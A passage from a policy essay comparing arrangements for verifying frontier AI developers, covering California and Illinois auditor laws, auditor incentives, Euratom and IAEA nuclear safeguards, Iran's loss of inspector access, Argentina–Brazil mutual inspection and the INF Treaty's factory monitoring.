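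Earlier versions of the bill offered companies much more legal protection than the enacted law does. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, the group that proposes a marketplace of private verifiers, as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions. In an early one, a developer sued over harm from a certified model could use the certificate as a defence against liability. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The enacted law includes neither protection, and although a court may consider an audit, the audit does not decide the case.

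Dropping the protection made the scheme safer but less attractive to companies. Suppose a certified model helps a thief empty someone's bank account. Under the early version, even a careless audit could have defeated the victim's claim. Now the victim's lawyers can ask what the auditor tested and how well, so a lenient auditor's certificate helps the company less in court. But a company that gains little from an audit may not buy one.

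The second law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits a company's controls for compliance with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), such auditors must register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. They may not audit their own work, and people who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not take part. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

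The law requires auditors to state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. These statements would let a foreign verifier tell a thorough audit from a shallow one, but the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

Applicants register without an examination. They describe their services, qualifications and procedures, and the agency publishes the information with a notice that publication is not an endorsement. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Accountants follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the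 registry at $5–10 million a year. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, arguing that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits. The chamber had an interest in fewer rules, but its point is fair, because a company could easily present a registration number as a mark of quality.

California and Illinois each have part of a working system. Illinois requires AI developers to be audited, but no state has vetted the auditors. California has a process for vetting auditors, though developers don't have to hire the ones it approves. A developer could use a verifier designated by California for its Illinois audit, which would give Illinois officials some assurance about the auditor. But Illinois law does not require this, and California's criteria may not exist before the first Illinois audits begin.

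### Who can dismiss the auditor?

The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to the Illinois law than to California's. Its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to hire an external auditor, strengthen their internal controls and set up a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company could replace an auditor it disliked or abandon the audit without breaking the law, though abandoning the audit would break a promise to the president.

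| Verifier | Who approves it | Who pays it | Who can remove it | What a good result gives the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for models | It is a public authority | The EU budget | Only a change in the law | No certificate; the model stays on sale |
| EU notified body | A member state | The company | The state or the Commission | Access to the whole EU market |
| Illinois auditor | Nobody | The company | The company, by hiring another | Proof of compliance, but no legal shield |
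| Verifier designated under SB 813 | A California agency | Usually the company | The agency; the company can also go elsewhere | Evidence that a court may consider |
| White House accord auditor | Nobody | The company | The company | Reputation |

Companies normally pay their own auditors. The main problem in Illinois and under the accord is that only the company can easily end the auditor's work, so the auditor risks more by being too strict than by being too lenient. A notified body also depends on fees, but a public authority can end its business if it is careless. Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois duty with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. Those platforms also pay their auditors, but the law bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row, a limit Illinois does not have.

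### Can Washington override the states?

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but a president cannot override state laws alone. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois passed its law despite his administration's strong opposition. Congress has been less willing to act against state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Crowell & Moring considers federal AI legislation unlikely in the near term and thinks the three state laws have in effect set a national standard.

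Two members of Congress, one from each party, have nevertheless published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would have the federal government license and oversee the private verifiers that large developers hire. This would fill the gap in the Illinois law, since a federal office could remove a careless auditor from the whole American market. Virginia has ordered a study of the same model.

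Illinois has already provided for such a law. Its emergency agency can designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's on incident reports and audits, and a developer may then comply with those rules instead. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also breaks Illinois law. The clause is useful for a federation because it avoids a second audit while preserving the state's power to punish. However, it only lets federal rules stand in for Illinois's, so the state could not use it to accept an audit done for California or the EU.

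Congress could also ban state rules without creating a federal audit. If it did so before 2028, the Illinois audit requirement would disappear before any developer had to meet it. State verifiers have no protection against this, whereas no single EU government can abolish the AI Office.

### Competition between verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that governments are too slow and have too few experts to write detailed tests for frontier AI. Under their proposal, a government would set the goals and license several verifiers, which would compete to develop better tests. Companies that passed would gain customers, and states could recognise each other's licences as they do for drivers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of SB 813 that partly followed this model. It would have created a state commission to set one standard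 for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. The final law left out the commission.

The comparison with drivers overlooks who chooses the examiner. A state examines drivers itself, and they cannot pay for a more forgiving examiner. Developers would choose their own verifiers, so verifiers may compete by being lenient. Customers can punish a lenient verifier only if they know it is lenient, and when the risk is a rare disaster, they may not find out until it happens, as with PIP's implants.

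The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's regulator on 473 factories. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

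The experiment changed several things, so it cannot show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure again than a developer's compliance with its own framework. But the old system in Gujarat had the same basic incentive as the Illinois law, and that incentive was enough to keep most violations out of the reports.

Illinois could copy much of the remedy. It already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, and legislators could add the auditors' pay to those fees and let the state choose the auditor. A version of the EU's rule for medical devices would also help, requiring developers to disclose every auditor they had approached or dropped. Assigning auditors would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can audit a frontier developer and many of their staff have worked for one or own shares in one. If only three firms were qualified and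 two had to withdraw because of such ties, the state would have no choice of auditor. It could still send a second team, perhaps from a government institute that would not need the developer's business, to repeat part of the audit.

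## Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

In most European Union countries, two inspectorates can check the same nuclear plants. One is part of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose inspectors work for the European Commission, and the other is part of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The two have spent about fifty years working out which tasks to share, and their record is the best available evidence of how a regional verifier can work alongside a global one.

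### Counting plutonium

Nuclear safeguards start with the operator of a plant, who declares the type, quantity, form and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records. They count the items, weigh some of them and send samples to a laboratory. After measuring a container, they can seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again.

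The IAEA judges how large a loss matters by the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material needed to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it. The agency also sets a target detection time, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The target is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready to use, three months for the same material in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

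Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel closes its accounts for the year:

| Item | Plutonium (kg) | Typical measurement error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 | 0.60 |
| Received | 400 | 1.20 |
| Shipped | 390 | 1.17 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 130 | |
| Closing stock as measured | 126 | 0.63 |
| Missing | 4 | 1.9 |

The missing 4 kg is half a significant quantity. The errors in this example are 0.5% for stocks and 0.3% for transfers. If they are independent, the error in the final figure is the square root of the sum of their squares:

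√(0.60² + 1.20² + 1.17² + 0.63²) ≈ 1.9 kg

If inspectors investigate every loss above 3.1 kg, which is 1.645 times this error, measurement error alone will trigger an investigation in 5% of years at a plant where no one is stealing. It would produce a loss of 4 kg or more only about once in 60 years. A loss that large still doesn't prove theft, because plutonium may have stuck in the pipes or a scale may need adjusting. The inspectors would measure again, check the seals and review the camera footage.

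With this threshold they would almost certainly notice a loss of 8 kg. At a plant ten times the size, with the same percentage errors, the error in the final figure would be 19 kg, and they would notice that loss only about 11% of the time. Large plants therefore need more frequent balances over smaller areas, and inspectors there depend more on seals and cameras. Specialists estimate the errors in different ways. *Statistical error model based and GUM based analysis* (2022) is meant to give laboratory analysts and safeguards evaluators a common understanding of the methods.

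### Two inspectorates, two questions

The Euratom Treaty took effect in 1958. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), the treaty's founders included safeguards mainly so that they could import nuclear material from the United States, which wanted to trace what it sold. Inspections were also a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

Euratom's inspectors have powers that most national AI institutes lack. They can enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with nuclear material, as far as their task requires. The Commission must consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment in its country. National officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay them. If someone refuses an inspection, the president of the EU's Court of Justice decides within three days whether to compel it.

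The Commission can also penalise a company directly by issuing a warning, withdrawing benefits, putting the plant under outside administration or taking its nuclear material away. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists eight cases between 1990 and 2006. Seven ended in warnings, and in the other the Commission put a German fuel company under administration.

The IAEA began inspecting these plants because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and obliges all its members except five nuclear-weapon states to accept the agency's safeguards. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own system, while the Soviet Union objected to letting Western Europe inspect itself. Under a compromise signed in 1973 and in force since 1977, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons deal with the agency as a group. Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps the central accounts and sends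 the agency monthly updates. The agency must take "due account" of how well Euratom's system works, but it also makes its own measurements.

Euratom checks whether companies use nuclear material as they declared, while the IAEA checks whether anyone has diverted it to nuclear explosives. A company that declared uranium for research and then used it to fuel a power station would break Euratom's rules, even if none of it went toward a weapon. In France, which has nuclear weapons, Euratom inspects all civil nuclear material, while the IAEA inspects only certain sites under a voluntary agreement.

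A country that relies on a regional body's accounting system needs a replacement if it leaves that body. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) describes Euratom as the central accounting system for all of Britain's civil nuclear plants under safeguards. Britain needed its own system ready before Euratom safeguards ended there in 2020. A country that left an AI federation would likewise need its own chip register if the regional body kept the registers.

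### One job, one person

Under the 1973 agreement, the two bodies were to avoid "unnecessary duplication", but for years they duplicated a great deal of work. At plants with less sensitive uranium, the IAEA sent observers to watch Euratom's inspectors, in equal numbers. At enrichment plants and plants handling plutonium, the two bodies formed joint teams. Both arrangements were meant to save effort, but two people often did the work of one, and operators had to accommodate both.

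In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the EU's energy commissioner agreed to replace these arrangements with the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle is "one job, one person". For example, one inspector counts fuel assemblies for both bodies, and quality checks show whether they can rely on the count. Euratom and the IAEA also plan inspections together, share laboratories, equipment, research and training, and replace visits with instruments where possible.

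Euratom and the IAEA each decide what they need to know and reach their own conclusions, partly because they are answering different questions. A federation of AI verifiers could work the same way. Country C's institute might accept country B's record of how a model behaved in a test, but still decide for itself whether that behaviour broke the rule.

Quality checks can take much less work than repeating every measurement, but they mainly catch careless inspectors and can easily miss a single false result. Suppose a Euratom inspector measures 40 containers and an IAEA inspector remeasures five of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 40 results are wrong, the second inspector has a 78% chance of finding at least one. If two are wrong, the chance is 24%. The IAEA would do better to measure for itself any container whose loss would matter a great deal.

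Short-notice inspections are also harder for two bodies than for one. The IAEA may give only 24 to 48 hours' warning of a random inspection that Euratom must attend, so Euratom keeps inspectors on standby. The IAEA has made some unannounced inspections without telling the Commission first. Lawyers still disagree about how far the IAEA can act alone under an agreement based on cooperation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency urges caution about applying the "one job, one person" principle without Euratom's involvement.

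Inspectors are scarce enough to make sharing worthwhile. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency's inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). That averages about ten days per facility. The agency has a few hundred inspectors and a regular verification budget of somewhat over €150 million a year. In 2016, Euratom's more than 130 inspectors carried out 1,167 inspections. Euratom made 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021.

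### What Iraq did not declare

Euratom and IAEA inspectors originally looked at little beyond declared material. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them on the site the inspectors visited. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered far more intrusive inspections.

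Better measurements would not have prevented this failure to detect. Accounting for every gram of plutonium at the invented fuel plant would have revealed nothing about an enrichment plant nearby. The agency had the right to request "special inspections" at other places, but states resisted them and it rarely used them. Soon afterwards, the IAEA met a second problem in North Korea, where it found a discrepancy it could not resolve. Its samples did not match what the country had declared about its plutonium, and North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

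In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States report on nuclear trade, research and plans as well as nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations in some circumstances and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium long after the rest has been removed. The protocol did not take effect for Euratom members without nuclear weapons until 2004, after all of them had ratified it. Some of its subjects lay outside Euratom's powers, so Euratom could not accept the new duties on its members' behalf.

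The protocol is voluntary, so what the agency can conclude varies widely between states. According to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still checking for undeclared material. An AI verifier should likewise distinguish between finding that a country's declared data centres followed the rule and the much stronger finding that the whole country did.

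### Iran and the loss of access

An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, first exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The IAEA then confirmed violations, and its board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The board consists of 35 governments. Ten seats are reserved for the leading nuclear states, three go to the leading nuclear states in regions that the ten leave out, and the general conference elects the other 22.

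The Additional Protocol helped in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors used it to visit three undeclared locations in Iran. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, according to a statement by the IAEA's director general. After years of questions, the agency still had no satisfactory explanation for the particles.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers broke down for reasons that had little to do with inspection. The United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA's reports showed that Iran was still meeting its terms. Iran then gradually stopped complying. The deal had limited enrichment to 3.67%, but by 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). At 60%, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A typical bomb would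 require further enrichment, to about 90%.

The IAEA lost access that same month. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that a bombing campaign began before they could. Israel and then the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites during the 12-day war, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA (2025) reported that they had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025. After another war began in February 2026, they could inspect only the Bushehr power plant.

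The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, a standard it repeated in a letter to Iran (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026, there were more than ten such quantities that it had been unable to check for 17 months. It reported that it was "not able to conclude" that nobody had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency could report this without finding that a diversion had occurred. An AI institute that has lost access to a model should also be able to report that it does not know, and a federation needs a rule for what its members do in that case.

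A state can also miss inspections through no fault of its own. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says that conditions outside Ukraine's control stopped the IAEA from checking some of the country's declared nuclear material in 2025. Treating those missed checks as a breach would punish Ukraine for the effects of the invasion.

Iran's case is more disputed. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China want attacks and threats to end before inspections fully resume. The United States, France, Germany and Britain reply that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Iran's position has some basis, because inspectors can't work safely under bombardment and a government that expects more strikes won't want to say where its uranium is. But these concerns do not justify refusing to give the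 agency any written account for more than a year. Governments could have a similar worry about AI inspections, since a register of data centres would also help an attacker choose targets.

Enforcement has not restored access either. Britain, France and Germany brought back earlier UN sanctions in September 2025 under a veto-proof clause in the 2015 deal, a move Russia and China rejected. That November the IAEA's board told Iran to report on its uranium "without delay", by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»*. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted in October against putting the matter on the Council's agenda. They lost, but either could still veto new penalties. The inspectors' findings gave the Council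 plenty to act on, and a better verifier would not have changed how Russia and China voted.

### Which tools would work for AI

Calls for an AI equivalent of the IAEA usually focus on the institution itself. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead examines 24 of the tools the agency uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have an AI counterpart. She considers how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could begin.

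The tools draw on three sources of information: what states report, what inspectors find, and other material such as news, satellite images or tips from governments. The agency compares these sources, so a false declaration must agree with evidence the state doesn't control to escape detection. This principle applies easily to AI and is probably more valuable than any one tool.

Krawec rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day and tags what it finds by country and facility. Analysts then check the entries for their assigned countries. A research group would not need any government's permission to build a public equivalent covering model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec gives voluntary reports by AI companies a medium rating because companies already publish some safety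 information but can stop at any time. A full inventory of a data centre's hardware gets a low rating because, in Krawec's view, it requires a central body that can compel developers to provide it.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal about a developer with something to hide. A state concealing a programme, as Iraq concealed its uranium enrichment, would not describe it in a scientific journal. The low rating for hardware inventories also seems too pessimistic for a federation, because the global body would not need to compel any company itself. A national regulator could require the inventories under its own law, and a regional body could collect them, keep the central accounts and send itemised lists to the global body, much as Euratom does for nuclear material.

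Inspectors could also count, seal and film AI chips, as they do with containers of uranium. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and only ASML makes the machines it needs, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. This concentration helps inspectors monitor new chips but not those already sold.

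The material balance carries over less well. Inspectors can weigh plutonium years after it leaves a fuel plant, but they cannot measure a chip's past computing afterwards, so compute accounting depends on records made at the time. Someone could also copy a model's files out of a data centre, and a later count of the chips would not detect it. Environmental sampling has no close equivalent, because a deleted model leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample.

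Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kg. The slow pace of nuclear rules therefore does little harm. Euratom's 2005 reporting regulation, for example, stayed in force until July 2025, about 18 months after the European Commission (2025) proposed its replacement.

One of Brundage's doubts also concerns time. Negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted Iran to need about a year to produce material for a bomb after deciding to do so, a period called "breakout time". If inspectors noticed within a month, governments would have 11 months to respond. A large AI training run might also leave time to respond, though less. If it takes 90 days and a verifier notices after 30, governments have 60 left. But copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. Monthly inspections could enforce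 a limit on training, but a rule against copying needs controls that prevent the transfer.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Verifiers may be able to follow the ten largest data centres but not the thousandth largest, and they may not find out that a company has switched off an important safety feature. In Iran, inspectors could measure enrichment much more easily than they could tell whether the government had decided to build a bomb. He suggests that AI systems might do some of the auditing, though he doesn't know which risks this would work for.

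In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) is more concerned with what happens after a violation. The IAEA can inspect, judge evidence and report, but penalties depend on the Security Council and individual governments. Governments founded the agency after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had persuaded them that nuclear weapons were dangerous, whereas experts still disagree about the worst dangers of AI. Wasil still thinks an agreement that held for 10 or 30 years could be useful, because researchers could use that time to learn how to control advanced systems.

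Neither writer thinks Iran shows that inspection is useless. Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but expects it to be insufficient, partly because Israel bombed Iran even though almost nobody doubted the agency's main findings. Agreement on those findings has since weakened. Israel National News reports that by November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna was accusing Grossi, the agency's director, of failing to condemn the attacks. A verifier can do careful technical work and still lose a government's trust because of what its director says about a war.

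Euratom avoids some of the enforcement problem because it does not need the Security Council. The Commission can penalise a company, and a court can order an inspection within three days. A regional AI body with similar powers could deal with a developer that refused access or falsified its records. But Euratom's members gave it these powers in advance, and it has used them mostly against companies that kept poor accounts of their nuclear material. Most of the penalties were warnings, and Euratom has never had to stop a member from secretly building a bomb.

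## Mutual inspection between Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. They had no shared authority like the European Commission, which Euratom's members had given power over their nuclear companies. Both countries had built enrichment plants that no foreign inspector could enter, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes as still the world's only bilateral safeguards agency.

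### Presidents first, inspectors later

In a dissertation on the two nuclear programmes, Dunlap finds that competition was strongest from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when both countries were under military rule. Each wanted to master every step from uranium ore to reactor fuel. The IAEA inspected the reactors and material they bought abroad, but not the plants they built themselves. In November 1983 Argentina announced, after first telling Brazil, that it had secretly developed an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil likewise told Argentina before announcing in September 1987 that it could enrich uranium, using centrifuges its navy had developed.

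Relations began to improve under military rule, when the two governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. They improved much further under the civilian presidents Raúl Alfonsín, who took office in Argentina in 1983, and José Sarney, who took office in Brazil in 1985. The two presidents set up a joint nuclear working group in November 1985. Sarney visited Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's centrifuge site at Aramar in April 1988. Each president saw the plant that the other had most reason to hide, though nobody measured any uranium on these visits.

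Formal checks came later. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, closed a deep shaft that the military had dug, apparently for a nuclear test. That November he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, approved a common accounting system and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, began reciprocal inspections. A bilateral agreement in July 1991 banned nuclear explosives and created ABACC to run the system. In December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, several years after they began inspecting each other.

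### Argentines inspect Brazil, and Brazilians inspect Argentina

ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro, with equal numbers of Argentines and Brazilians. Most of its inspectors work for nuclear regulators, laboratories and other national bodies, which lend them for particular missions. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. An Argentine engineer has no obvious reason to cover up a Brazilian theft, and knows how nuclear facilities operate from working in Argentina. Borrowing inspectors also lets ABACC use scarce specialists without employing them all year.

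Both countries pay for ABACC and must guarantee its independence. But the governments choose the inspectors and could agree to inspect each other leniently, so other countries needed a separate check.

The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) covers all nuclear material in both countries. Its four parties are Argentina, Brazil, their joint inspection agency ABACC, and the IAEA. ABACC keeps the central accounts, as Euratom does in Europe, and sends the IAEA all its inspection reports. ABACC and the IAEA take samples from the same randomly chosen items, but the IAEA also makes its own measurements, and each body must reach its own conclusion.

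The agreement also limits how far the IAEA has to rely on ABACC. The planned amount of IAEA inspection at each plant holds only while ABACC sends its reports and does its share of the work. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has fallen short, a committee of all four parties must meet as soon as possible and may propose a new amount. A federation of AI verifiers could use a similar clause, giving country B an automatic right to run more tests if country A's institute ran fewer.

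The IAEA's board may report a country to the UN Security Council without proof that nuclear material was diverted. It can do so if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted, but it must first give the country a chance to reassure it. The country cannot take that finding to arbitration. Under the bilateral agreement, a serious breach by one country entitles the other to suspend or end the agreement. This penalty is risky because ending the bilateral agreement would also end the four-party one. The risk is smaller now that both countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would still require them to accept IAEA safeguards.

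### What Brazil screened at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was about to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. IAEA inspectors who arrived in April could not see many of the centrifuge parts. Brazil said it was protecting a design with two magnetic bearings instead of one, which it considered a valuable commercial secret. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil wanted to keep the machines covered because it worried that it would otherwise have only two hours to cover them before inspectors came in.

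The inspectors needed to know where the uranium went, but not how the centrifuge bearings worked. If 10,000 kg of natural uranium containing 71 kg of uranium-235 enters a plant, the product and the waste should together contain about 71 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors can check this by weighing and sampling the cylinders, without seeing a centrifuge. But the figures would still balance if someone fed in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and took the product out the same way. Someone could also reconnect the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium. To rule out both, inspectors had to see the pipes and valves.

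In October 2004, Brazil reportedly showed IAEA inspectors the pipes and valves at its centrifuge plant but not other centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). More technicians came in November, and the IAEA then accepted an arrangement that let Brazil cover the bearings in the plant's first section. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the dispute was delaying the plant's opening, which gave Brazil a reason to compromise. The plant opened in May 2006. Inspectors would have had less leverage if it had already been running. An AI verifier should likewise agree on what it may see before a data centre opens.

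Critics thought Brazil was asking for special treatment. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge plants. Inspectors had accepted screens at Brazil's small pilot plant, but Resende would process far more uranium, so the normal errors in accounting for it could hide a larger theft. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* doubted the commercial explanation altogether. It suspected Brazil was hiding the origin of its centrifuges, because there was evidence that a former employee of a German centrifuge developer had helped with them.

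That suspicion was never proved, but the problem could easily come up with AI. Inspectors who count chips in a Chinese data centre might learn from the serial numbers that a dealer had smuggled some of the chips past American export controls. China would therefore have a reason to cover the chips even if it was following every rule in the AI agreement. The two sides could agree that inspectors will report only the number and type of chips, but the American government would find it hard to ignore what its inspectors had seen.

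### A submarine and an unsigned protocol

As of early 2025, neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed the Additional Protocol, which helps the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear work. Brazilian officials argue that their country has already accepted enough constraints, because its constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activity and both ABACC and the IAEA inspect it. They also point out that the countries with nuclear weapons have not disarmed. But ABACC mainly checks declared material, so it cannot fully replace the protocol. According to the IAEA, its director general, Rafael Grossi, who is Argentine, said at ABACC's 30th anniversary that both nuclear programmes had grown a lot and would benefit from "a commensurate safeguards approach".

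Argentina and Brazil both dislike the stricter inspection system in the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the governments that coordinate nuclear exports agreed to accept the four-party agreement in place of the protocol, for the time being, when deciding whether to sell enrichment technology. This gave both countries less reason to sign the protocol. Mutual inspection makes each country watch the other, but it doesn't give either a reason to demand the stricter system.

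Brazil is also building a nuclear-powered submarine. The four-party agreement allows "special procedures" for nuclear material used in propulsion, so a navy can keep its reactor secret. Brazil must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement must not give the agency classified knowledge of how the material is used. Normal safeguards resume when the material moves from propulsion to other nuclear work.

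The difficult question is when the special procedures begin. If they begin only once the fuel is in the submarine, inspectors can follow the uranium through the fuel factory. If they begin when the uranium leaves the enrichment plant, inspectors may lose track of it for years. Australia, which also plans to acquire nuclear submarines, will receive sealed reactors from its allies, whereas Brazil will enrich uranium and make the fuel itself. Brazil opened talks with the IAEA in 2022, but they had not produced an arrangement by mid-2025. An AI agreement with a military exemption would need an equally exact boundary, since the same chips can train a medical model and a weapons model on the same day.

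### Why the two countries could do it

Four conditions helped mutual inspection work. Civilian presidents wanted to bring their armed forces under control, and an outside commitment made it harder for the military to revive a weapons programme. The two nuclear programmes were at a similar stage, so neither country was giving up a large lead. The two countries had well under a hundred nuclear sites between them. The IAEA could reassure the rest of the world, which neither country could do by vouching for its neighbour.

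These conditions occurred together in only one case, so nobody can tell which ones were essential. Money probably mattered too. Nuclear Engineering International reports that construction of Argentina's plutonium plant at Ezeiza stopped in 1990 after technical and financial difficulties. A country can more easily open its programme to a rival when the most worrying parts are already failing. The rivalry was also fairly mild. Physics Today describes the countries as "rivals rather than mortal enemies", and they had not fought each other since the early 1850s.

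### Thirty Americans at a Soviet factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other than Argentina and Brazil were, but they also inspected each other, though more narrowly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recount that 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

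The Votkinsk factory made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors stayed at the gate instead of roaming the workshops, and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. From 1990 they also had an X-ray machine that could tell the two stages apart. Each side could therefore protect most of its factory's secrets while showing that no banned missile was leaving.

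| | Argentina and Brazil | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the inspectors? | The two governments put them forward, and ABACC assigns them | Each government sends its own |
| What may they see? | All nuclear material, though some equipment may stay covered | At the factories, large vehicles and containers leaving the gate |
| Who else checks? | The IAEA | No outside body |
| Who declares a breach? | Either government, or the IAEA's board | Either government |
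| What can follow? | The other country ends the agreement, or the board goes to the Security Council | The other country withdraws |

The two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. No outside inspectorate existed to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

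### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

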